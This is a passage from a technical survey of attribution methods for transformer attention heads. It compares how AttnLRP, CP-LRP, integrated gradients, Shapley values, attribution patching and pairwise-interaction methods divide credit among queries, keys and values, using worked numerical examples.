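With a baseline of zero, the factor that changes last is credited with the whole product, so each row can be read as how often each factor changes last. The value changes last every time under CP-LRP, half the time under LTP's default, and a third of the time under equal thirds.

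### The proof that grouping matters

AttnLRP has two rows in the table because its shares depend on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues used the numbers 2, 3 and 4 to prove that its rule for products violates implementation invariance. If a program computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the rule works backward, giving 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, then splitting the second 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. If a program instead computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

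The two programs compute the same function, so they have the same derivatives. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to every factor in both programs. Researchers had already found that rearranging a network's activation functions or normalization layers could make LRP violate implementation invariance. The new proof shows that multiplication alone is enough to cause a violation.

A factor's credit halves at each multiplication between it and the output. If a program multiplies eight factors one at a time, the last factor gets half of the credit and the first two get 1/128 each. If it multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, every factor gets 1/8. Splitting credit equally at each multiplication therefore satisfies Anonymity for that step but does not guarantee it for the whole product.

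If token A supplies the 2 and token B supplies the 3 and 4, B gets either 18 or 12, depending on the grouping. Where the programmer puts the parentheses therefore determines whether B appears to matter more than A or the same amount.

### Participants in groups

In game theory, Owen's value is a version of the Shapley value for participants who belong to groups formed in advance. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group change one after another. Halving gives exactly this value when the program's parentheses define the groups.

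| Order of changes | Gets the 24 | Query and key together? | Key and value together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Value | Yes | Yes |
| Key, query, value | Value | Yes | No |
| Query, value, key | Key | No | Yes |
| Value, query, key | Key | Yes | No |
| Key, value, query | Query | No | Yes |
| Value, key, query | Query | Yes | Yes |

Four orders keep the query and key together. The value changes last in two of them, the query in one and the key in one, so the value gets 12 and the query and key get 6 each. Keeping the key and value together instead gives the query 12 and the others 6 each. Averaging over all six orders gives each factor 8.

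This is why the second grouping gives the tokens 12 and 12. It puts B's key and value into one group, and the tokens get their Shapley values with A and B as the participants. Ordinary attention instead groups A's query with B's key, so it groups factors by their role in the head.

How the factors are grouped matters less when the baseline is not zero. DeltaTrace also handles one product at a time, multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor, and its shares depend on the grouping. In the example of the firm's foreign spending, multiplying the amount by the price first gives shares of about 8.1 for the amount, 61.9 for the price and 16 for the exchange rate. Multiplying the price by the exchange rate first gives 9.5, 61.9 and 14.6. The symmetric rule for all three factors gives 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

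These differences are small because grouping changes only how the interaction among all three factors is divided. The factor outside the group gets half of this interaction and the other two get a quarter each, whereas the symmetric rule gives each factor a third. The three-way interaction is only 5.5 of the 86 in the spending example, but it is the entire 24 when all the factors start from zero. AttnLRP uses a zero baseline, which makes the differences as large as they can be.

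Freezing gives 0, 0 and 24 under both groupings if the value takes all the credit at every multiplication that includes it. However, the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ doesn't specify which factor is the value, so someone has to label it. CP-LRP therefore replaces AttnLRP's dependence on the order of multiplication with a dependence on labels.

### A test on two equivalent networks

You and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a program can multiply the keys by the values first. This saves time on long texts because the program doesn't have to compute a weight for every pair of positions.

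The researchers built two small networks with linear attention to classify images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Each network computes queries, keys and values, performs two matrix multiplications and ends with a linear layer. The networks share learned weights and classify 85% of the images correctly. They differ only in whether they first multiply queries by keys or keys by values.

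For each method, You and colleagues measured the correlation between the pixels' shares in the two networks:

| Method | Correlation between the networks | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 in both |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.79 means the two explanations are similar but clearly different. One reason they don't differ more may be that part of the output comes from positions attending to themselves. When one position supplies the query, the key and the value, it gets all the credit under either grouping, so only terms that combine different positions can be credited differently.

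The low correlations with leave-one-out are harder to interpret. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because integrated gradients has it and still disagrees with leave-one-out. But any method with completeness has to disagree with leave-one-out to some extent on a network made of products. The test is strong evidence that AttnLRP depends on the implementation, but weaker evidence about which method gives the right shares.

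### Is the order part of the explanation?

A defender of LRP could reply that an explanation should include the order of computation. Achtibat and colleagues present LRP as following the flow of activations through the network in reverse, and it can only do this if it uses the operations the network performed.

The reply is convincing for internal quantities. A network that multiplies queries by keys computes attention weights, and one that multiplies keys by values first does not, so an attribution that gives credit to attention weights can't be the same for both. In ordinary attention, there is also a good reason to group the query with the key, because they affect the head's output only through the attention weight. If "where to read" and "what to read" are the two participants, and the query and key split the credit for "where to read", there is a sound argument for giving 6 to the query,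 6 to the key and 12 to the value.

Letting credit depend on the order of multiplication is hard to justify for tokens or pixels. Engineers choose the order for speed, and a model with linear attention can use one order during training and another while generating text. The order doesn't change how the model responds to its input, so it shouldn't change the credit a pixel receives.

In softmax attention, the credit a value receives can still depend on the order of operations. Some programs divide the exponentials by their sum before multiplying by the values, while many faster ones multiply first and divide at the end. If a method treats the division as multiplication by a reciprocal and halves the credit at each product, the value gets half of the credit in the first program but a quarter in the second. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the softmax as a single operation, so the grouping depends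 on its designers' choice rather than on the program.

The question matters more as researchers automate LRP. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which assigns a rule to each basic operation in the graph that a software library records for computing derivatives. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in the graphs of 15 networks. Users no longer have to write new rules for each type of model. The disadvantage is that the recorded graph contains whatever grouping the programmer or the library chose.

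The order of operations can affect credit even in a sum. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing credit in proportion to the absolute size of the two terms. Suppose a program computes $6 - 4 + 2 = 4$ and the result has a credit of 4. If the program adds 6 and −4 first, the 6 gets a credit of 1.2. If it adds −4 and 2 first, the 6 gets 3. The rule for linear layers described earlier would give the 6 a credit of 6 in both cases, because it keeps the signs of the terms.

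In their test on an image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias passed credit only through the final multiplication in each attention layer and skipped the softmax. This choice makes the method easier to compare with existing versions of LRP, but the test does not show how much grouping matters when credit also flows to queries and keys.

### Treating the attention block as one operation

You et al. suggest applying one rule to a larger attention block instead of a separate rule to each multiplication. They compare this to a remedy for image networks, where researchers merge a normalization layer with the layer before it and then propagate credit through the combined layer. They leave developing such a rule to future work.

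For linear attention, the three-factor version of AttnLRP's rule would be enough, since it gives 8, 8 and 8 for any order of multiplication. With a softmax, the block is no longer a simple product, but one could still apply integrated gradients or the Shapley value to the queries, keys and values together. The shares would then depend only on the function the block computes, the baseline and the choice of participants. Integrated gradients would require derivatives at several points for each block, which would lose some of LRP's speed advantage.

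Even with larger blocks, credit still depends on how operations are grouped between layers. Suppose an earlier block produces a query of 3 by multiplying three factors, and a later block multiplies that query by a key of 4. A rule that splits credit equally within each block gives the key 6 and each of the three earlier factors 2. If one block contained both steps, all four factors would get 3. To make the shares depend only on the whole network's function, a designer has to treat the whole network as one block, which means the method is no longer layer-wise.

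## The softmax between scores and weights

A method that gives credit to queries and keys has to pass it back through the softmax, which the rules for sums and products don't cover.

A small head with one coordinate that reads from two tokens is enough to compare the methods. The query is 2. The first token has a key of 2 and a value of 1, and the second has a key and value of 0. The scores are 4 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the output is 0.982.

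### How the weights respond to a score

The weights sum to one, so they compete. Raising one score increases that position's weight and lowers all the others. The effect on the head's output is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses when it traces credit to queries and keys. A higher score raises the output only if that position's value is above the current output. If all positions have the same value, no score makes any difference.

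When every score is zero, the softmax gives each of $N$ positions a weight of $1/N$, so the head still outputs the plain average of the values. In the example, removing the query lowers the output from 0.982 to 0.5.

When one score dominates, the gradient through the softmax is close to zero, so it gives little information about why the head attends to that token. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.018 when it is 0.982. If the first score in the example rises from 2 to 4 and then to 10, the score times its derivative falls from 0.210 to 0.071 and then to 0.0005. Over the same range, the drop in the weight from resetting the score to zero grows from 0.381 to 0.482 and then to almost 0.5.

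### AttnLRP's softmax rule

Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax with its tangent, a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores. Each weight becomes a sum of one term per score, plus a remainder $b_j$:

$$a_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i}\,s_i + b_j = a_j\Big(s_j - \sum_i a_i s_i\Big) + b_j$$

Each score then gets credit in proportion to its term, as in a linear layer. From the credit of its own weight, score $i$ gets the fraction $s_i(1 - a_i)$. From the credit of every other weight, it gets the fraction $-a_i s_i$. Adding these up gives the rule:

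$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

In the example, AttnLRP first halves the output's credit of 0.982, so the first value and its weight get 0.491 each. The second weight gets nothing because its value is zero. The first score then gets $4 \times (0.491 - 0.982 \times 0.491) = 0.035$, which the query and key split, 0.018 each. The other 0.456 of the first weight's credit goes to the remainder, which AttnLRP doesn't pass further back.

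*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that this rule is the same as applying gradient times input to the softmax alone, so AttnLRP has the same problem with dominant scores. Here the query's share is exactly a quarter of what gradient times input would give it, because AttnLRP halves the credit twice before it reaches the query.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that when a weight is close to one, the remainder captures all the credit and the flow stops. They consider this tolerable inside attention because half the credit has already gone to the values. For a softmax that stands alone, such as the one that produces a classifier's probabilities, they suggest flattening the output by raising the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. In their own experiments, they leave out the classifier's softmax and start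 from the scores before it.

### The dispute over conservation

Ali and colleagues want every layer to pass back all the credit it receives, so CP-LRP skips the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues accept this standard for products and normalization layers, which output zero when their inputs are zero. They reject it for the softmax, which outputs $1/N$ when all its inputs are zero. They compare this output to the bias in a linear layer, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. LRP has always let biases absorb credit, so Achtibat and colleagues regard the credit the softmax absorbs as preserved.

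They also have a practical argument against forcing the softmax to conserve credit, as earlier versions of LRP for transformers did. Those versions either divided the remainder equally among the scores or passed each weight's credit straight to its own score. Both methods can give credit to a score of zero, and the next step back divides by that score. In the example, dividing the remainder equally would give the second score a credit of 0.228. If that score came from a two-coordinate query and key whose products were 5 and −4.999, it would be 0.001, and the query's two coordinates would get credits of about 570 and −570. On a question about a Mount Everest article, Achtibat and colleagues found that these versions produced credits as large as $10^{15}$ in Llama 2 7B, while AttnLRP's and CP-LRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

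Leaving out the remainder and rescaling the other terms is no better, because it can reverse signs. The linear part of the second weight in the example is $0.018 \times (0 - 3.928) = -0.071$, but the weight itself is positive.

These are good reasons not to force the tangent to conserve credit, but the comparison with a bias justifies only part of what AttnLRP absorbs. For the first weight, the remainder is 0.911, and the default weight accounts for only 0.5 of that. The other 0.411 is the error from approximating the softmax curve by its tangent. In a long text, this error makes up nearly all of the remainder. If the head reads from 1,000 tokens and still gives the first a weight of 0.982, the remainder is 0.789, but the default weight is only 0.001.

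The default weight of 0.5 need not receive any credit. If the baseline sets the query, keys and values to zero, the head's output is also zero, because the weight multiplies values of zero. A method that treats the whole head as one function can then divide the full output of 0.982 among the query, keys and values.

Credit lost at the softmax also adds up over many layers. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended relevance propagation to image transformers of many designs. In one comparison, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the total credit, while freezing the attention weights retained 0.82. Freezing the weights skips the softmax, so the remaining loss must come from other operations. AttnLRP's rule located objects in images better, but Nishankar and colleagues call its result a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" and chose frozen weights as their default. *Layer-wise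 Target Propagation* made the opposite choice, giving up completeness for a more stable gradient.

Freezing the weights is still common in recent work. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, another 2026 method, alongside CP-LRP as doing so. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend skipping the softmax in standard image transformers when speed matters, because a less noisy version of their rule takes more computation and only slightly improves the results.

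### Six divisions of one output

For the small head, the methods give these shares:

| Method | Value | Query | Key | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the weights (CP-LRP) | 0.982 | 0 | 0 | 0.982 |
| AttnLRP | 0.491 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.526, with 0.456 absorbed |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.734 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.982 |
| Shapley value from zero | 0.661 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.982 |
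| Leave-one-out | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 1.946 |
| Gradient times input | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 1.123 |

The value, query and key in the table belong to the first token's score and weight. The second token gets no credit because its key and value are at the baseline.

Changing the value alone produces 0.5, and another 0.482 is added only when the query and key have both changed too. If the value changes last, which happens in a third of the orders, it gets the whole 0.982. In the other orders, it gets 0.5, and whichever of the query and key changes later gets 0.482. The Shapley value averages these credits over all the orders, which gives the value 0.661.

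Integrated gradients moves the query, key and value together. At a fraction $t$ of the way, the score is $4t^2$ and the output is $t$ times the first weight. The value's share is the average weight along the line:

$$A_v = \int_0^1 \frac{e^{4t^2}}{e^{4t^2}+1}\,dt = 0.734$$

The query and key divide the other 0.248 equally. The two methods disagree because the softmax makes the head no longer multilinear.

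Saturation affects integrated gradients too, though less severely. If the query and key were both 10, the score would be 100, and the weight would approach one early on the path, while the value was still small. The query and key would therefore get only 0.027 each. The Shapley value would still give each of them a sixth of the output, because it depends only on whether each factor is present, and the query and key are as necessary as before.

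A longer text increases the share of the query and key. With 1,000 tokens and a weight of 0.982 on the first, removing the query removes almost all of the output. If the other tokens' keys and values are zero, the Shapley value assigns about 0.33 each to the query, key and value, as it would for a plain product of three factors. The value's share in the table is large partly because there are only two tokens.

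AttnLRP assigns the query 0.018, which is too low to defend as a measure of how much the query mattered. Removing the query causes a drop of 0.482, and both complete methods that treat the head as a whole assign it at least 0.124.

### Adding 10 to every score

The softmax depends only on differences between scores. If both scores rise by 10, from 4 and 0 to 14 and 10, the weights and the output stay exactly the same. AttnLRP's credits do not:

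| Scores | Weights | Credit of first score | Credit of second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 14 and 10 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.124 | −0.088 | 0.035 |

The changes cancel, so the total stays the same, as does the amount absorbed. But the credits of the individual scores grow without limit as the constant grows.

AttnLRP's softmax rule conflicts with Affine Scale Invariance, the axiom that shares must not depend on an input's units or zero point. Its shares depend on the zero point, though not on the units, because the rule multiplies each score by a slope and so always measures from a score of zero. A score of zero has no special meaning in the softmax.

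An explicit baseline solves the problem only if it shifts by the same amount as the scores. With the value fixed at 1, raising both scores and their baselines by 10 leaves the integrated gradients results at 0.482 and 0, the same as with the original scores and a baseline of zero. If the baseline stays at zero while the scores rise, the results are 1.69 and −1.21. Liang and colleagues avoid this in DeltaTrace by multiplying slopes by the change in each score between two runs, so a constant present in both runs cancels.

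Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. BERT's key bias is such a vector, so it has no effect on the attention weights.

The constant can distort the credit for tokens, depending on where it comes from. In the example, changing the keys from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5 raises both scores by 10, and AttnLRP then gives the keys 0.062 and −0.044. If the extra 5 is a learned bias, the rule for linear layers assigns the bias its part of this credit, and the tokens keep 0.018 and 0 as before. If the extra 5 comes from a component shared by all the embeddings, the tokens get the whole 0.062 and −0.044, so the second token appears to reduce the output because of a constant that does not affect the softmax.

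### Structural bias and linearization error

You et al. describe two errors that passing credit through the softmax can introduce, both measured against leave-one-out. They call the first structural bias. Equal scores produce equal, nonzero weights by default, not because of evidence from the input. They argue that LRP then spreads credit evenly over the inputs, although removing inputs already close to zero would change almost nothing.

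This description is not quite right for AttnLRP's scores, because the rule multiplies by the score. A score of zero therefore gets no credit, and the default goes into the remainder. The older rule produces an even spread when it divides the remainder equally.

Linearization error comes from using the slope at one point to estimate the effect of a large change. You et al. focus on scores that are large but similar. The weights are then nearly equal, and the slopes give little indication of which input matters, yet removing one input could change the output a great deal.

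Suppose the scores are 10 and 10 and the values are 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5. Resetting the first score to zero lowers the output by almost 0.5, and resetting the second raises it by almost 0.5. AttnLRP gives the scores credits of 1.25 and −1.25, which have the right signs but are two and a half times too large. In the earlier example, with scores of 4 and 0, it gave the first score far too little credit. The tangent can therefore give too much or too little credit, and multiplying all the credits by a constant can't correct this.

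### Replacing queries and keys in attribution patching

Researchers who look for the parts of a model responsible for a behavior face the same problem with gradients. Their standard test is activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts, replace one internal quantity in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how the output changes. This is leave-one-out with a baseline from another prompt.

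Each replacement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching takes less computation because it estimates the effects of all the replacements together, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between each original value and its replacement by the gradient. Researchers can then test the highest-ranked components directly. These tests show which components the estimate ranked too high, but researchers may never test one that it ranked too low.

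Kramár and colleagues found many such omissions, especially among queries and keys. Many of the queries and keys that attribution patching missed in the language model Pythia-12B substantially changed an attention weight when replaced, as one would expect if saturation was responsible. In the small head, suppose the second prompt produces a query of 0. Replacing the original query with this one lowers the output by 0.482, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.071.

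Their correction recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \sum_j \big(a_j^{\text{new}} - a_j\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j^{\text{new}}$ is the weight computed from the replacement query and the original keys, and $F$ is the model output under study. In the small head, the new weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the gradients with respect to the weights are the values, 1 and 0. The estimate is $-0.482 \times 1 + 0.482 \times 0 = -0.482$, which is exactly right because the output is linear in the weights.

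Keys take more work, because each key affects the weights of every query that can read from it. Recomputing the weights for each key in turn would take time proportional to the cube of the text's length. But replacing one key changes only one score per query, and that query's other weights all change by a common factor. Kramár and colleagues use this in a method that takes no longer than the attention computation. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

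On the Pythia-12B prompt pair they examined, this correction produced most of the improvement for attention. Their full method also handles cases where a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, by repeating the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time.

The correction fixes the leave-one-out estimate, which a search for important components needs, but it doesn't divide the credit. It moves the query and key from the last row of the six-method table to the row above, where each gets 0.482.

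*RelP* (2025) replaces the noisy gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from relevance propagation. It holds the attention weights constant, so it can't credit a component for changing where a head attends.

### Errors beyond the attention head

The corrected estimate still relies on a gradient for everything after the softmax. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. They found that the full network's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

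Zhang and Wang conclude that local fixes, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. The conclusion is sound, but the 750% figure is for neurons, with a correction that uses their local curvature. Recomputing the softmax exactly is a different operation that removes the error at that step.

Their alternative adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate is

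$$\hat\Delta = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

One extra backward pass gives the second term without computing all of $H$. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into several steps and repeat the calculation at each one.

In the small head, when the query falls from 2 to 0, the second-order estimate is a loss of 0.207. This is closer than 0.071 to the true loss of 0.482, but still less than half of it. Five steps give 0.481. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. A score that measures the size of the second-order term relative to the first can be used to identify which components need the extra computation.

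### When two tokens carry the same information

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect can make an important key look irrelevant. If we add a third token to the example, with the same key of 2 and value of 1 as the first, the two matching tokens each get a weight of 0.495, and the output is 0.991. Removing one of their keys lowers the output by only 0.009, because the softmax moves most of the lost weight to the other token. Removing both lowers it by 0.324.

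Leave-one-out gives too much credit in a plain product, but here it gives the keys too little, because either key alone can produce most of the effect. The query doesn't have this problem, since removing it resets all the scores at once and eliminates the full 0.324. With the values held fixed, the Shapley value divides that 0.324 into 0.213 for the query and 0.055 for each of the two keys.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). They prove that the gradient of a score becomes small when all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally to the output, even if the attention weights have large gradients. They compare it to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Stopping only one would not have saved the prisoner, so if we test one soldier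 at a time, we would conclude that neither caused the death.

They looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights, counting cases in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and made nearly equal contributions. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects when each was removed alone.

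Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature only during the backward pass. In the example with three tokens, a temperature of 2 changes the weights from 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009 to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The third token, whose value is 0, gets about seven times as much weight as before, so the gradient again reflects the difference between reading from that token and reading from the other two. GIM also treats the divisor in normalization layers as a constant and halves the gradient at each product, as AttnLRP does.

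The higher temperature is a practical adjustment, not one derived from axioms. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on one model's results on two datasets. They acknowledge that a joint effect is the right target only if the change being studied would affect several scores together. Replacing a query usually does this, but replacing a single token's key does not. The number of routes from an early layer to later scores grows so quickly that Edin and colleagues assume a change there affects all the competing scores.

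## Reporting query-key interactions instead of dividing them

Giving each participant a single share of the credit doesn't show whether the participants acted together or separately. With a query of 3 and a key of 4, the product $qk$ and the sum $2q + 1.5k$ both equal 12. With a baseline of zero, the symmetric rule gives the query and the key 6 each for both the product and the sum. But removing the query lowers the product by 12 and the sum by only 6. One way to keep this information is to report the product's 12 as undivided credit for the pair.

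Reporting the pair also avoids some of the earlier disagreements between methods. When token A supplied a query of 2 and token B a key of 3 and a value of 4, integrated gradients and the Shapley value over tokens divided the output of 24 differently. An explanation that lists interactions assigns the 24 to A and B jointly, so it doesn't have to divide the credit between them.

### Pure interactions

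To compute the pure interaction of a group $S$, the part of the output that vanishes when any member is at its baseline, switch each subset $T$ of the group from baseline to input, record the output, and add up the results with alternating signs:

$$\phi_S(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ has the members of $T$ at their actual values and everything else at baseline. Mathematicians call this formula the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the resulting terms Harsanyi dividends. For a query and a key, it has four terms:

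$$\phi_{qk} = f(q,k) - f(q,k') - f(q',k) + f(q',k')$$

With a baseline of (1, 2), the product of 3 and 4 gives $12 - 6 - 4 + 2 = 4$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that only this method reports on groups of every size and satisfies four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the interactions sum to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Null feature:** a group gets zero if the function ignores one of its members.
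- **Linearity of zero-valued functions:** adding a function for which a group gets zero doesn't change that group's result.
- **Baseline test:** a group gets zero if the output stays constant whenever only its members vary and everything else is at baseline.

To see why these are enough, suppose the function is a pure interaction of a group $S$. Any group with a member outside $S$ gets zero credit, because the function doesn't depend on that member. Any smaller group inside $S$ gets zero by the baseline test, because the function stays at zero while the rest of $S$ is at baseline. All the credit must therefore go to $S$ by completeness. Every other function is a sum of pure interactions, and the third condition lets us treat each interaction separately.

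The list does not include anonymity, because reporting a product whole, unlike dividing it equally, does not require judging that the factors should be treated equally.

But the baseline matters as much as before. The baseline test makes sense only if the baseline represents absence, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no such baseline. They suggest that these methods may be a poor choice for such models.

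### Methods that stop at pairs

Twenty participants form more than a million groups, so practical methods usually report only on single participants and pairs. They then have to assign the interactions of larger groups to single participants or pairs, and some methods divide even a pair's interaction.

The Shapley-Taylor index assigns each single effect to its factor and each pairwise interaction to its pair. It divides an interaction among three or more factors equally among the pairs it contains. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. For a query-key product of 12, the first application gives the query and the key 6 each. Each share is half the product, so it still depends on both factors, and the second application splits it into 3 for the query and 3 for the key. The 3 assigned to the query both times is the query's own effect, the 3 assigned to the key both times is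 the key's own effect, and the two mixed parts add up to an interaction of 6.

| Method | 3 × 4: each factor alone | 3 × 4: the pair | 2 × 3 × 4: each factor alone | 2 × 3 × 4: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3 | 6 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0 | 12 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it a fault that Integrated Hessians assigns part of the pair's effect to the single factors. With a baseline of zero, changing the query alone has no effect on the product, so a result of 3 for the query alone is wrong. Their augmented version first computes all the single and pair effects with the alternating sum, subtracts them from the function, and applies Integrated Hessians only to the remainder. This corrects the result for two factors, but with three, the method still assigns part of the product to each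 factor. Their condition allows this when an interaction involves more factors than the method can report together.

If we give each factor its own effect plus half of every pair it belongs to, all three methods return 6 and 6 for the first product and 8, 8 and 8 for the second. So the leak is harmless if we only want a single share for each factor, but it misleads anyone who reads the table to learn which factors have an effect on their own.

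### Similarity between two inputs

Before researchers applied pairwise attribution to attention scores in large language models, they used it on similarity models. These turn two inputs, such as two photographs, into vectors and take the dot product. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, begin with a case in which one matrix $W$ produces both vectors:

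$$Wx \cdot Wx' = \sum_{i,j} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_i\, x'_j$$

$W_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix. Each term belongs to one feature from the first input and one from the second. For example, suppose each vector has one coordinate. The first vector is 3, the sum of contributions of 2 and 1, and the second is 4, the sum of contributions of 5 and −1. The four terms are 10, −2, 5 and −1, which sum to 12, the product of 3 and 4.

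For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP. It runs relevance propagation separately for every coordinate of the two output vectors, multiplies each feature's credit in one input by each feature's credit in the other, and sums the products over the coordinates. This takes much less memory than tracking every pair of neurons through every layer. In networks that use only rectifiers (functions that replace negative numbers with zero) and have no biases, the resulting terms sum exactly to the similarity.

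They tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer by training a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, and BiLRP's table of digit pairs was closer to the true matches than the tables from three simpler methods. They also applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an image network that rated neighboring frames of a soccer video as similar. BiLRP traced a sizable part of that similarity to a stationary corner flag, so the rating was misleading as evidence that the network could recognize a moving player.

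*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts BiLRP to transformers and points out that the method's robustness depends on how relevance is propagated inside each encoder. Leaving the final dot product whole solves only part of the problem, because BiLRP still has to halve, freeze or otherwise divide the products inside the encoders' attention heads.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the four-term formula for $\phi_{qk}$, replacing the query and key with an image and a caption. Their baselines are a black image and a row of padding tokens. They average each encoder's derivatives along a straight line from its baseline, as integrated gradients does, and multiply the two results. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes this method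 and BiLRP as the same kind of matrix product, with the two matrices computed differently. Apart from numerical error, Moeller and colleagues' terms sum to the interaction between image and caption. They sum to the similarity itself only if every comparison involving a baseline scores close to zero.

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. Moeller and colleagues chose images with two different objects that the caption also mentioned. The words for an object and the region showing it together contributed positively to the score in 97.1% of cases, while the words for one object and the region showing the other contributed negatively in 65.6%. Giving each word a single share of the score would have added together its interactions with the matching and mismatched regions. However, they attributed the score to a late layer of each encoder, where a position already contains information from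 its neighbors.

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues hid random sets of image patches and words, then fitted single and pairwise terms to the resulting similarities. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) later applied the approach to BiomedCLIP. To compare methods, Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one image and measured how much of an explanation linked each word positively to its own picture and negatively to the others. With four named objects, Shapley values scored 0.37, where chance is 0.25. Their own method scored between 0.81 and 0.86, and Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92.

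This test measures the information that single shares leave out, so a low score doesn't mean the shares are wrong. Moeller and colleagues' method did much worse at finding the sets of patches and words that raised or lowered the similarity most. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because the method omits the effects of single patches and words, as well as interactions within the image or within the caption.

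### An attention score as a sum over feature pairs

Attention scores are dot products too, and Kamath and colleagues expand them in the same way to explain why a head attends to a position. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few active features, a constant bias $b$, and an error $\varepsilon$ that the features miss:

$$x = \sum_i z_i f_i + b + \varepsilon$$

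Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly it is active. Substituting this sum for the vectors at the query position and the key position gives

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\,(W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K f_j) + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}\Big)$$

where $z'_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. They sum exactly to the score, and researchers read them in order of size, with a description of the feature on each side.

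*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists the bias terms, which pair the query features with the key's bias, the key features with the query's bias, and the two biases with each other. Including these terms makes the expansion equivalent to choosing a baseline in which every feature is off. Suppose a query of 3 consists of 2 from a feature and 1 from the bias, and a key of 4 consists of 2 from a feature and 2 from the bias. The interaction between the two features contributes 4. The single effects are 4 for the query feature with the key's bias and 2 for the key feature with the query's bias. The two biases contribute 2, which is the starting score at the baseline, where the query is 1 and the key is 2.

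Normalization and rotary position encoding complicate the expansion in real models. If the model normalizes its vectors before computing queries and keys, Kamath and colleagues replace the normalization with a linear approximation. Rotary position encoding also makes the score depend on position, and the features don't contain information about position.

QK attributions explain why a head attended somewhere, but not what the model used the information for. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in an attribution graph. For a link from feature $s$ at one position to feature $t$ at another, the contribution of head $h$ is

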